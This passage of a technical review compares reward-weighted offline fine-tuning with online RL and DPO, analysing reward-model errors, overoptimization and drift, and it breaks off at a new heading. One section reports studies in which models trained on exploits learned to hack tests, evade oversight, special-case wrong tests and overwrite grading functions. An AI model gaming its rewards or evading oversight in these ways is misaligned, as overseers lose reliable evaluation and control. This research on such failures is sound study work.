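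Scoring more responses makes the reweighted average more precise but doesn't reduce the reward model's errors. Collecting more comparisons reduces the errors from random disagreement between annotators. It doesn't remove a preference for length that the annotators share, because the reward model correctly learns that preference from biased labels.

The same distinction applies to averaging the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number k of independently trained reward models grows, the optimal policy for their average score approaches the optimal policy for their expected score at a rate of 1/√k. The latter is also the best policy for true reward if the models' errors cancel out, but it keeps any bias the models share. Reward models that start from the same language model often share errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a score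 is right. The proof uses the exponentially reweighted policy, so it applies directly here.

Matrenok and colleagues found that policies became less biased toward length when training used the reward scores directly than when it first converted them into pairwise preferences, which discard the size of the difference between scores. Reward weighting keeps that information, so it may share this advantage, but their experiments used regression on rewards rather than a weighted likelihood.

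With resampling, a length bonus also makes the responses in the next dataset longer, so the bias can compound.

### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

The formulas above need to know how errors relate to quality. Huang and colleagues instead ask how bad the outcome can be when only the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's responses is known. They compare best-of-n with a better policy, and measure how well the reference policy covers it by

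C = average of π_better(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y from the better policy.

If the better policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n large enough compared with C, the true reward that best-of-n loses relative to the better policy is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/n + √n × ε.

As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, but the second rises because the sample also contains more overrated responses. Choosing n to balance the two gives a loss that shrinks roughly as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general, whereas the best possible algorithm's loss shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate would therefore reduce the worst-case loss of best-of-n only about 100-fold.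 This gap closes when no response is much more than C times as likely under the better policy as under the reference policy. This holds for tasks where answers are either right or wrong and the better policy picks evenly among the right ones.

These results apply directly to fine-tuning on the best of n responses per prompt, at least for the ideal policy. Exponential weights have a similar weakness. The exponentially reweighted policy is the optimum under a KL penalty, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that this penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to reward errors. In some cases no choice of β achieves a loss proportional to ε.

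The remedy in both works penalizes the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio and so punishes large increases in rare responses more heavily. At inference time, Huang and colleagues reach the optimum of this objective by giving responses the weights

w = max(0, (r − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the average weight is 1. These weights are zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. They are non-negative and increase with reward, so they would be valid in a reward-weighted loss too.

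In the earlier example with one overrated response, exponential weights with β = 1 gave that response about 70% of the probability. Linear weights give it 0.9% and split nearly all the rest among the four common responses: 0% to the one that scored 1, 25% to each of the two that scored 2, and 50% to the one that scored 3. Huang and colleagues tested their method on grade-school mathematics. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while their method left it about unchanged.

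Two reward models with the same average error ε can lead to very different policies if one errs on mediocre responses and the other on the responses that selection will favour. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) objects that the analysis by Huang and colleagues focuses on broad estimation error and misses how a few extreme proxy scores can dominate the weights. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that what matters is the reward model's accuracy among high-quality responses. A more selective remedy is to lower the scores of responses whose scores are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n by subtracting an uncertainty estimate that is larger for atypical responses. Developers could apply the same correction to a dataset before computing weights.

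### Chance errors in preference data

The reward model's training data are another source of error. If a kind of response appears in only a few comparisons, its estimated quality depends heavily on luck. *Sail into the Headwind* distinguishes two ways this can harm a policy that learns from a fixed set of preferences. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins a comparison by chance and training makes it too likely. In Type II, a good response loses by chance and training makes it less likely than before.

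The proofs use a simple problem with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. For Type I, the dataset covers the best response well but includes a poor one in only one comparison. If the poor response wins by luck, DPO and several related methods train the policy to favor it more and more strongly over the better response, despite the limited evidence. With at least about 10% probability, the learned policy's mean true reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. For Type II, the initial policy is already the best available, and an unlucky comparison lowers its mean true reward by more than 0.1, again with at least about 10% probability. A penalty for departing from the initial policy doesn't prevent either failure.

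The proposed method, POWER, addresses Type I by choosing the policy that does best under a pessimistic reward function, which fits the comparisons but scores the policy as low as possible. This adds a term to the preference loss that raises the likelihood of the winning responses, divided by their length. A winning response that appears once among thousands contributes very little to this term compared with a well-covered one. In the three-response problem, even a small weight on this term recovers the best policy.

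These results apply to reward weighting only by analogy, because POWER and DPO train on pairs and don't use a separate reward model's scores as weights. For Type I, the comparison favours reward weighting because its loss is already a likelihood. If a filter keeps 1,000 responses, one that scored high by chance gets only 0.1% of the weight. This protection fails if exponential weights magnify the chance score, or if the reward model learned from a few lucky comparisons to overrate a kind of response that is common in the scored dataset.

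Type II errors are harder to avoid. If the reference policy gives a particular excellent response 30% of the time and the reward model scores it below the threshold, filtering gives it no weight. Its probability then falls as training makes other responses more likely. POWER alone also fails in the Type II example. *Sail into the Headwind* therefore adds dynamic labels, which shift each preference label during training toward the policy's current preferences. Updates from rarely compared pairs fade before the policy has moved far, while well-covered pairs still determine what it learns. Standard reward weighting has no equivalent, because it treats a low score the same whether the reward model had much evidence for it or almost none.

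Tests on language models with 8 billion parameters support the combined method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, its length-corrected win rate was 4.5 to 13 points higher than DPO's across four setups. The largest gain came with a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons from other models, where POWER without dynamic labels gained 11 of the 13 points. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't separate the effect of reduced exploitation from that of other changes to the loss, such as dividing by length.

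## Does the trained model stay within the data it was trained on?

The ideal reweighted policy assigns zero probability to responses outside the dataset, but a trained language model always assigns them some probability. This is because it computes the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) with a softmax, a function that never outputs exactly zero.

The weighted loss does little to keep the chance of unscored responses small. A policy that follows the ideal one 90% of the time and gives arbitrary, unscored responses the other 10% has an average loss at most −log 0.9, or about 0.1 nats, above the minimum. By comparison, the loss on a single 200-token answer can easily reach 100 nats. Lambert calls fine-tuning on fixed data mode-covering, meaning that the loss mainly forces the policy to spread its probability over everything in the data. Online RL averages over the policy's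 own responses, so a KL term directly penalizes responses that the reference policy would rarely give.

A more basic problem is that developers want the model to answer new prompts, for which the dataset contains no responses. The limits on the ideal policy don't apply to those prompts, and the trained policy's behaviour depends on how the network generalizes.

### How training changes unseen responses

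Since all responses share the network's parameters, a small update on response y to prompt x, with learning rate η and weight w, changes the log-probability of another response y′ to a prompt x′ by about

η w(x, y) × ∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and the dot is the inner product. If similar parameter changes would make both responses more likely, the product is positive and y′ gains probability too. The weight multiplies this side effect as much as the direct one. An overrated response with 20 times the usual weight therefore also raises similar unseen responses 20 times as strongly.

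*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that analyses fine-tuning through this kind of expansion, tracks the probabilities of various responses during training. Rephrasings of a trained response that were not in the training data first become more likely, then less likely over later epochs (passes through the data). Responses to other training prompts keep becoming more likely as answers to the wrong prompt throughout training, though more slowly than the right answer does. The thesis suggests this may explain some hallucinations, since a model could reuse a phrase from one answer where it doesn't belong. Under reward weighting, a phrase that the reward model overrates could spread in the same way to prompts where it was never scored.

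A toy example shows how a length bonus could lead a policy to write answers longer than any in its data. Suppose a model stops after each sentence with the same probability s, so its answers average 1/s sentences. The dataset contains answers of 1 to 20 sentences, with an average of 5. With equal weights, the best fit is s = 1/5, and about 1% of the model's answers (0.8²⁰) exceed 20 sentences. If the reward model scores longer answers higher and reweighting raises the average to 10 sentences, the best fit becomes s = 1/10. About 12% of the model's answers (0.9²⁰) are then longer than any the reward model scored.

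A real network could learn that answers in the dataset never exceed 20 sentences, but it could also learn to write more in general and exceed that length. In a single pass over fixed data, the reward model never scores these longer answers, so training doesn't reinforce them further.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained by online RL on correct answers alone wrote shorter and shorter responses. The paper attributes this to reinforcement of the most efficient route to a correct answer. The models' entropy also fell quickly, so their responses became less varied. The behavior that generalizes to new prompts depends on the features that the selected responses share, and a reward model's length bias is only one possible influence on those features.

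### Where the responses came from

If the reference policy generated the dataset and every response has equal weight, training has no systematic direction at the start. The average gradient of log π over the policy's own responses is

Σ π ∇log π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

With unequal weights, the average first update is proportional to the covariance between the weight and ∇log π. The policy therefore moves toward whatever features correlate with high scores, whether they reflect quality or the reward model's errors. Once the policy has moved, training on the dataset also pulls it back toward the original policy, which generated the responses.

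When people or another model wrote the responses, training moves the policy toward their style even if all the weights are equal. The policy can therefore end up far from the reference policy without any influence from the reward model. It can then produce responses that the reward model scores less reliably, although the shift itself isn't exploitation.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared four ways of training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions. Two methods sampled answers from the current policy, and two used fixed data from outside it. Within each pair, one method only reinforced correct answers, while the other also made incorrect ones less likely. At the same accuracy, the models trained on the policy's own samples stayed much closer to the original model than those trained on outside data. Making incorrect answers less likely made little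 difference.

One of the methods that stayed close fine-tunes the policy on its own answers, continually resampled and filtered for correctness, so it doesn't directly test a single pass over fixed data. However, when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset generated by an RL-trained model, it learned the new task and retained old skills about as well as the RL-trained model. This suggests that fixed data can work as well as fresh samples if the distribution is right.

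They also prove that, of all the distributions that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL divergence from a policy is the one produced by keeping only that policy's correct samples. The same theorem applies when "correct" means passing a reward model's threshold, even if a response passes only because of a reward error. Small drift from the original policy therefore doesn't guarantee little exploitation.

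*SRFT* (2025) also suggests that supervised fine-tuning can move a model further than necessary. It compares the output probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at different stages of training. When online RL followed supervised fine-tuning, performance improved while the output probabilities moved back toward those of the original model.

### Many epochs and small subsets

With unlimited data, filtering to the top tenth of responses moves the ideal policy only 2.3 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy that generated them. But if the dataset is finite and has one response y for each prompt x, the policy with the lowest possible loss always repeats that response. Its KL divergence from the reference policy on that prompt is −log π_ref(y | x), which is 100 nats for a 200-token response if the reference policy's log-probability averages −0.5 per token.

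A single pass over the data usually stops far short of memorizing it, but each further epoch moves the policy closer. The number of epochs and the learning rate therefore affect drift as much as the choice of weights. A policy that repeated an unfiltered sample from the reference policy would have the same average quality as before, so memorization alone isn't exploitation. But if the sample was filtered, the policy also memorizes the overrated responses in it.

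Training for many epochs may bring the policy closer to the dataset on the training prompts, which would fit the thesis's finding that unseen rephrasings lose probability in later epochs. The dataset has no responses to new prompts for the policy to converge on, so more training can instead strengthen its general tendencies on those prompts.

A strict filter trains the model on habits that are common in the kept responses only by chance. Suppose developers keep 100 of 10,000 responses, and consider 200 features of style that each appear in half of all responses and have no relation to reward. About six of these features will appear in at least 60 of the 100 kept responses by chance. In the full dataset, such a feature would rarely stray more than one percentage point from 50%. Training reinforces these accidental patterns along with the ones linked to reward, and repeats them in every epoch.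 Rising-threshold training is especially prone to this problem because it uses smaller and smaller subsets.

### Losses that also push responses down

With non-negative weights, the loss has a minimum where the policy matches the reweighted data, but negative weights can remove that minimum. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) analyses the basic online RL update applied to a fixed dataset, with a reward of 1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones. The objective then improves without limit as the probability of any bad response approaches zero, so training keeps lowering that probability and eventually damages the rest of the model. In the paper's tests on grade-school mathematics, this method lost accuracy as the policy moved away from the one that had generated the data.

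Online training avoids this failure because the model rarely samples a response that has become very unlikely. In offline training, developers can avoid it by dropping the bad responses, which turns the method into reward-weighted training. Le Roux and colleagues find that this makes training stable and keeps the policy closer to the data distribution μ. It also limits how much the policy can improve before it needs new samples.

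They show, too, that subtracting a constant c from every reward adds the term

−c × KL(μ ‖ π)

to the loss. A positive c therefore rewards the policy for moving away from the data, while a negative c holds it closer. This affects the variant that Mukherjee and colleagues tried, in which they subtracted the average reward. If the average is positive, the subtraction weakens the anchor that non-negative weights provide.

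DPO also pushes responses down, and its loss depends only on how much the probability of the better response has grown relative to that of the worse one. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show that this can favour responses absent from the data. In their example, there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B half the probability each and never gives C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. If the trained policy gives A with probability a and B with probability b, the DPO loss is

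log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The DPO loss is zero whenever the policy gives B zero probability and A more than zero. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody compared C with anything. PPO with a KL penalty can't reach this policy, because its optimum gives zero probability to anything the reference policy never produces, which here includes C. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any policy PPO can find by optimizing a reward model fitted to the same comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be found by PPO in this way.

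The example shows what the DPO loss permits, but training may not lead there. Suppose C starts with a small positive probability, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each response. DPO's updates then wouldn't change C's score, and if A and B started out equally likely, C's probability would only fall. It could rise if B started out more likely than A, or if the responses shared parameters. Xu and colleagues tested DPO on small neural networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses, and found that it raised the probability of one response outside its training data from 0.11 to 0.23.

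Larger models show related effects. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes cases where preferred responses become less likely even as the preference loss improves. The lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, even when training uses a single prompt and one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses became less likely on test data. The thesis on learning dynamics attributes such drops to a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response shifts most of the freed probability to the response that was already most likely. This effect adds up over many examples and can outweigh the direct push towards preferred responses.

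Reward weighting creates no such incentive to move probability outside the data. If a filter keeps response A and drops response B, the loss is −log a, where a is the policy's probability of giving A. A policy that gives A 10% of the time has a loss of 2.3, and the loss reaches zero only when the policy always gives A. If both responses have positive weight, the optimum divides all the probability between them. In either case, putting any probability on C, which is outside the data, raises the loss above its minimum.

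DPO's failures are therefore weak evidence about reward-weighted training. Updates to shared parameters can make unseen responses more likely under both methods, but a weighted likelihood loss at least penalizes this on the training prompts.

Xu and colleagues' tests on a safety dataset also show how much DPO depends on the match between the model and its data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time, and 71.8% of the time when they fine-tuned it on safe responses from the same dataset before DPO.

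### Learning to hack from filtered data

Several experiments directly test whether models extend exploits to new tasks. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking that did minor harm raised successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight also raised hacking that required the model to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the behaviour spread. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, a model trained on harmless exploits tried to hack chess games 94% of the time.

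How far reward hacking spreads beyond the exploits used in training depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with some types held out of training. After fine-tuning on the other types, GPT-OSS models used the held-out exploits much more often. Qwen models did so only when explicitly prompted to hack.

The training data in these experiments consisted of exploits, so they show what could happen if a reward model gave exploits high scores and a filter failed to remove them. Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) tested whether a model could learn to hack from data with every exploit removed in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and test cases, one of which was wrong. A program counted as a hack if it included a special case to pass the wrong test.

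They generated the training data by adding an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. Under this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected for honest ones, and used another language model to help remove any remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automated judge had missed. This left 146 responses, all with honest code.

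They then trained the model on these responses in two ways. In the control condition, the training prompts kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. In the other, they deleted it so the responses appeared to answer a neutral prompt, a change they call recontextualization.

On held-out problems of the same kind, the model trained with the instruction deleted hacked significantly more often than before training, while the control model hacked less often. Azarbal and colleagues report that training on honest responses with the instruction deleted produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction kept. A commenter on the post objected that this comparison is misleading, because a model trained with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

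The main objection is that training reinforced the reasoning the model wrote before its code, as well as the code itself. The filter removed dishonest programs but kept responses whose reasoning focused on the tests. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In some traces, the model considered working around the incorrect test but then wrote honest code. The labels were therefore perfect only for the final program. Training on the programs alone would separate the effect of the code from that of the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this experiment would be valuable.

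Another possibility is that a model's outputs carry subtle traces of its instructions that only the same model can pick up. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. With the instruction deleted, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with. But in every case, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so hidden traces specific to one model can't explain the whole effect. An error in the automated judging is also unlikely to explain it, because they saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

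This experiment shows that removing every exploit from a dataset doesn't guarantee that the trained model will exploit less. It doesn't show that ordinary filtering causes hacking, because ordinary filtering keeps the prompt the same, and the control condition with an unchanged prompt reduced hacking. Deleting the instruction had the same effect as using data from a different policy. The responses came from a model under pressure to pass the tests, so even with equal weights, training on them would move the neutral model toward that kind of reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

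Changing the prompt in the opposite direction can reduce exploitation. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those responses paired with prompts that permit it. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions allow misbehaviour. In the paper's experiments, this reduced sycophancy, special-casing of incorrect tests and overwriting of the functions that graded the model's code. It also made models less likely to lower the quality of their chat responses by overfitting evaluation criteria. The method left the flawed training signal unchanged, so the improvement came from pairing the responses with different prompts.

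## Has offline reweighting exploited reward models less than online RL in experiments?

A fair test has to measure gains in both proxy and true reward, because a method that barely optimizes the proxy can't exploit it much. None of the main comparisons fully meets this standard. They date from 2023 and used policies of at most 8 billion parameters.

### ReST and PPO in machine translation

The result most favourable to offline training comes from the paper by Gulcehre and colleagues that introduced ReST, a method with two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the current policy translates each source sentence many times, a reward model scores the translations, and these samples join the original human translations in one dataset. Each Improve step trains the policy only on examples from this dataset that score above a threshold, which rises between steps to as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.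 Each Improve step continues from the previous step's policy at a lower learning rate. With only one Grow step, the dataset stays fixed.

The comparison with PPO used the IWSLT 2014 German–English benchmark, with 100 sampled translations per sentence and 16 million in all. The reward model, Metric X, judged each translation against the source sentence without seeing a human translation. The table gives average scores on validation sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100:

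| Training | Average proxy reward | Gain over supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.9 | – |
| ReST, one round of sampling, no filtering | 71.9 | 1.0 |
| ReST, one round of sampling, four filtering steps | 77.8 | 6.9 |
| PPO | 71.6 | 0.7 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. PPO's BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues read PPO's drop as a sign of possible reward hacking.

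The strongest point in ReST's favour is that it avoided the drop in BLEU despite gaining about ten times as much proxy reward as PPO. However, the comparison doesn't hold KL divergence equal, so PPO may have moved further from the supervised policy even though it gained less proxy reward.

The PPO baseline was also weak. It scored slightly below the policy trained on unfiltered samples, whose loss didn't use the scores. PPO gained only 0.7 points from 24 million samples, so it hardly optimized the reward, and its lower BLEU score could come from unstable training as easily as from exploitation. With a single baseline, we can't tell whether the problem lies in online RL or in the settings of that run.

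It is still plausible that PPO exploited the reward model. When Gulcehre and colleagues tested the reward model by hand, repeating a translated sentence sometimes raised its score, regardless of the original translation's quality. A policy that learned to repeat itself would gain proxy reward and lose BLEU, because the extra words wouldn't match the reference. PPO's translations would show whether this happened.

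BLEU is a rough check on quality because it gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. The paper that Gulcehre and colleagues cite for Metric X has "Stop using BLEU" in its title. ReST also trained on the human translations that passed its filter, which may have kept its wording close to the references.

ReST may also have exploited its reward model. Its proxy reward rose by 6.9 points while its BLEU score stayed the same. If BLEU stands in for true reward, the gap between proxy and true reward grew for ReST too, which would be exploitation without overoptimization. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, so at least some of the gain was real, but they didn't rate PPO's translations.

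ReST also used the reward model outside the loss. In each Improve step, Gulcehre and colleagues trained for 500,000 updates and kept the checkpoint with the best reward-model score. This required scoring new outputs from the checkpoints, so the procedure wasn't strictly limited to the fixed dataset. The scores only decided which checkpoint to keep, which makes this a much weaker search than PPO's. In a separate test, three filtering steps followed by best-of-200 sampling reached the highest possible score, above that of the human translations. At that point, the scores can no longer be used to tell better translations from more successful exploits.

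### Offline training on preferred replies

A second comparison used a chat assistant and checked the results with a different reward model. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-LoL, which weights each response by its advantage and leaves out responses whose advantage is negative. The advantage is the response's reward minus an estimate of the reference policy's reward on the same prompt. The full method also multiplies the weight by the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), clipped between 0.1 and 1.9. Without that ratio, A-LoL is a form of reward-weighted training.

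They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used about 143,000 conversations in which annotators had compared two replies. The reward-based offline methods trained only on the preferred replies. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the training scores, and another with 6.5 billion scored the final policies on test prompts. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| Training | Score from the larger reward model | Average reply length |
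|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Equal weights | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Reward as weight | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| Advantage as weight | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| Full A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 |

PPO learned to give very short replies. Its score rose from 54.8 to 64.0 on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, but changed little on two of the three sets of requests for help and fell from 49.4 to 45.9 on the third. Short, safe replies may have been an easy way to raise the smaller reward model's score. If so, PPO exploited this more than the offline methods could, because their data contained few such replies. However, the larger reward model also scored PPO's replies above the reference policy's, so by that measure PPO hadn't overoptimized.

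The offline methods had an advantage unrelated to exploitation because they could imitate replies that people had preferred, while PPO started from the reference policy and learned about those preferences only through the reward model. Training with equal weights, which ignores the reward model, raised the score by 7.2 points. Using the reward as the weight raised it by 10.1, so about 70% of that gain came from imitation alone. A fairer comparison would start PPO from the equal-weight policy.

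The reward model did add useful information. Baheti and colleagues examined the 50 preferred replies with the lowest advantages and found that 26 were unsafe, 2 expressed inappropriate opinions, and the rest were also low quality. A filter can correct such mistakes in the human labels by dropping these replies, without searching for new responses.

The evidence on stability is mixed. On the validation set, the reward-weighted methods varied no more between seeds than equal-weight training did, while DPO varied considerably more. PPO's final scores varied least, with a spread of 0.2 points, so its poor result was consistent across seeds. Baheti and colleagues had tuned PPO's settings on one seed, trying four learning rates. A-LoL needed clipping, because without it the probability ratios fluctuated so much that training broke down.

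Those ratios also show roughly how far the policy drifted. In full A-LoL, 66% were above 1.9 and 23% were below 0.1, so the policy had clearly moved from its starting point. The change per token can still be small, since raising each token's probability by 1.6% makes a 40-token reply about 1.9 times as likely.

Human ratings support A-LoL's quality but don't allow a comparison with PPO, because Baheti and colleagues didn't include PPO or the simpler weighted methods in them. On requests for help, judges preferred full A-LoL's reply 53.5% of the time and the dataset's preferred reply 30.7% of the time. For DPO, the figures were 47.8% and 42.8%, even though DPO had the higher reward-model score. The larger reward model may therefore have overrated DPO's long replies, which makes it an imperfect measure of true reward.

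Reward gaming was clearer in an experiment that trained a 355-million-parameter model to reply to Reddit comments. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and unusual vocabulary. PPO produced generic replies that scored well on fluency, safety and vocabulary but not on engagement or likely upvotes. A-LoL raised the total from 2.93 to between 3.15 and 3.28, depending on the version, when trained on upvoted replies, and from 2.87 to between 3.13 and 3.18 when trained on downvoted ones. But the same five scores served as both the training reward and the test, so A-LoL's higher totals could reflect either better replies or subtler exploits.

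### When reweighting gained little

In two other studies from 2023, reward-weighted training on fixed data made so little progress that it had few opportunities to exploit anything.

Hu and colleagues compared exponential weighting, filtering and PPO using policies and reward models of 8 billion parameters. They also tested conditional alignment, which writes each response's reward into its training prompt and then asks the trained model for a high-reward response. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10:

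| Training | Average rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 6.45 | – |
| Exponential weighting | 5.62 | 64 |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human judges also ranked exponential weighting last, with PPO and conditional alignment tied for first. They ranked filtering above the starting model, but GPT-4's average ratings did not. The judges assessed content, clarity and tone but not truthfulness, so they could have missed some kinds of exploitation.

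The weights in this study favored high-reward replies only slightly. With rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and β = 5, exponential weighting can raise the ideal policy's average proxy reward by only about 0.2 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. Filtering out all replies with below-average rewards would raise it by about 0.8. This small shift is unlikely to explain why exponential weighting did worse than the starting model. A more likely cause is the dataset, half of which came from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Those comparisons include replies that annotators had rejected, and such weak weighting would still train the policy to imitate them.

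Conditional alignment matched PPO using the same responses and scores as exponential weighting, so the fixed dataset held enough information to train a much better policy than exponential weighting produced. These results do not suggest that exponential weighting limited exploitation better than PPO. Hu and colleagues noticed that PPO's answers always contained phrases such as "Here is" or "Here are some". PPO may have learned this habit because the reward model gave it higher scores, but the judges still rated PPO's answers highly.

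The other study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), compared online methods with different losses in its main experiments. The methods were PPO, advantage-weighted regression, and a new method called APA. Advantage-weighted regression uses exponential weights based on advantages. APA replaces the weighted likelihood with a squared error that pulls the policy's log-probabilities toward a target. All three methods kept generating new responses, so these experiments did not test offline training.

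On a dialogue dataset, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training for models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters, while advantage-weighted regression and APA remained stable. On Stack Exchange questions, advantage-weighted regression was unstable at every setting tested with a 7-billion-parameter model. Weighting by reward therefore doesn't guarantee stable training when the policy keeps generating its own data.

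In these experiments, PPO's proxy reward itself fell, so the decline isn't evidence of exploitation. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, which grew large enough to dominate the reward once the policy had drifted too far. Without the penalty, PPO reached a higher reward but moved much further from the reference policy. The experiments show problems with optimization and drift, but showing exploitation would require an independent measure of quality.

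In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues tested reweighting on fixed data. They scored all the prompts and responses in the dialogue dataset with the reward model, then trained the two smaller models on them with advantage-weighted regression. This method did better than another offline method, but offline training improved little on supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the dataset's responses were too different from what the policy would now write. Because the policy gained little proxy reward, we can't tell from this experiment whether reweighting would have resisted exploitation had it worked better.

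### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Tasks with known answers allow a more direct check on whether a higher score means better responses. Mukherjee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three-step conversations about questions from six datasets. GPT-4o graded each conversation out of 10, and its overall grade served as the reward. They also measured how often the final answer was correct. In the version where the model wrote out its reasoning, training with the reward as the weight had these effects on four of the datasets:

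| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | GPT-4o grade before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | 38% → 79% | 6.47 → 7.12 |
| SciQA (science questions) | 50% → 92% | 7.00 → 7.64 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 28% → 71% | 5.87 → 5.59 |
| CoSQL (database queries) | 20% → 65% | 5.65 → 4.91 |

On MMLU and CoSQL, accuracy rose while the proxy reward fell, which is the opposite of exploitation. But the method was meant to raise the proxy reward, so the gain in accuracy can't have come from optimizing it successfully. Much of the gain may come from a change in the format of the responses. The untrained model's 28% on MMLU is close to chance for questions with four options, yet GPT-4o gave its answers 6.57 out of 10 for accuracy. Training also raised the share of responses that marked their reasoning in the requested way from 54% to 98%. The untrained model may often have reached the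 right answer but not given it in a form that the accuracy measure recognized.

The grade was an even poorer guide to accuracy on MathDial, a set of mathematics tutoring dialogues. Fine-tuning on only the highest-graded conversations produced the highest average grade, 2.46, but only 5% accuracy. The version of reward weighting that first subtracts the average reward reached 19% accuracy with an average grade of 1.88. Selecting for high grades on a fixed dataset can therefore favour something other than correct answers. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their methods with supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not with online RL, so the results don't show whether offline or online training exploits the grader more.

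*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared fixed and fresh data using a gold reward model, but with DPO instead of reward weighting. The 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled comparisons in a dialogue dataset. Offline DPO trained directly on those comparisons, while iterative DPO first fitted a separate reward model to them. In each of three rounds, the current policy then generated several responses per prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on that pair.

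The gold model rated iterative DPO's responses higher for policies of both 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Three rounds of new samples improved quality even though a learned reward model selected the training pairs. Any exploitation wasn't severe enough to cancel this benefit, though three rounds may be too few for serious overoptimization to appear. In *CroCo*'s Danish tests, by contrast, offline DPO gained more than the online version.

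Part of the benefit came from the reward model itself, which judged generated responses more accurately than the preferences implied by the DPO policy's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues built an offline method that keeps the dataset's responses but also trains on the reward model's estimate of how likely each one is to win. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%. Comparing an online method that uses a reward model with an offline method that doesn't can therefore exaggerate the value of fresh samples. A learned reward can also be useful on fixed data, without any search for new responses.

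Even an accurate reward may add little when the weights are mild. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained on human-written programs with rewards based on test results. There was no learned reward model to exploit, so the experiment isolates how well reweighting uses a mostly reliable signal. The percentages below show how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved a problem on the first attempt:

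| Problems | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.5% | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| Interview level | 7.0% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| Competition level | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

Exponential weights helped on the hardest problems but did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the others. One reason may be that these weights never reach zero. Wu and colleagues standardized the rewards within groups of four programs before exponentiating them. If only one program in a group is correct and the others fail in the same way, the three incorrect programs together still receive roughly a quarter of the total weight.

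### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

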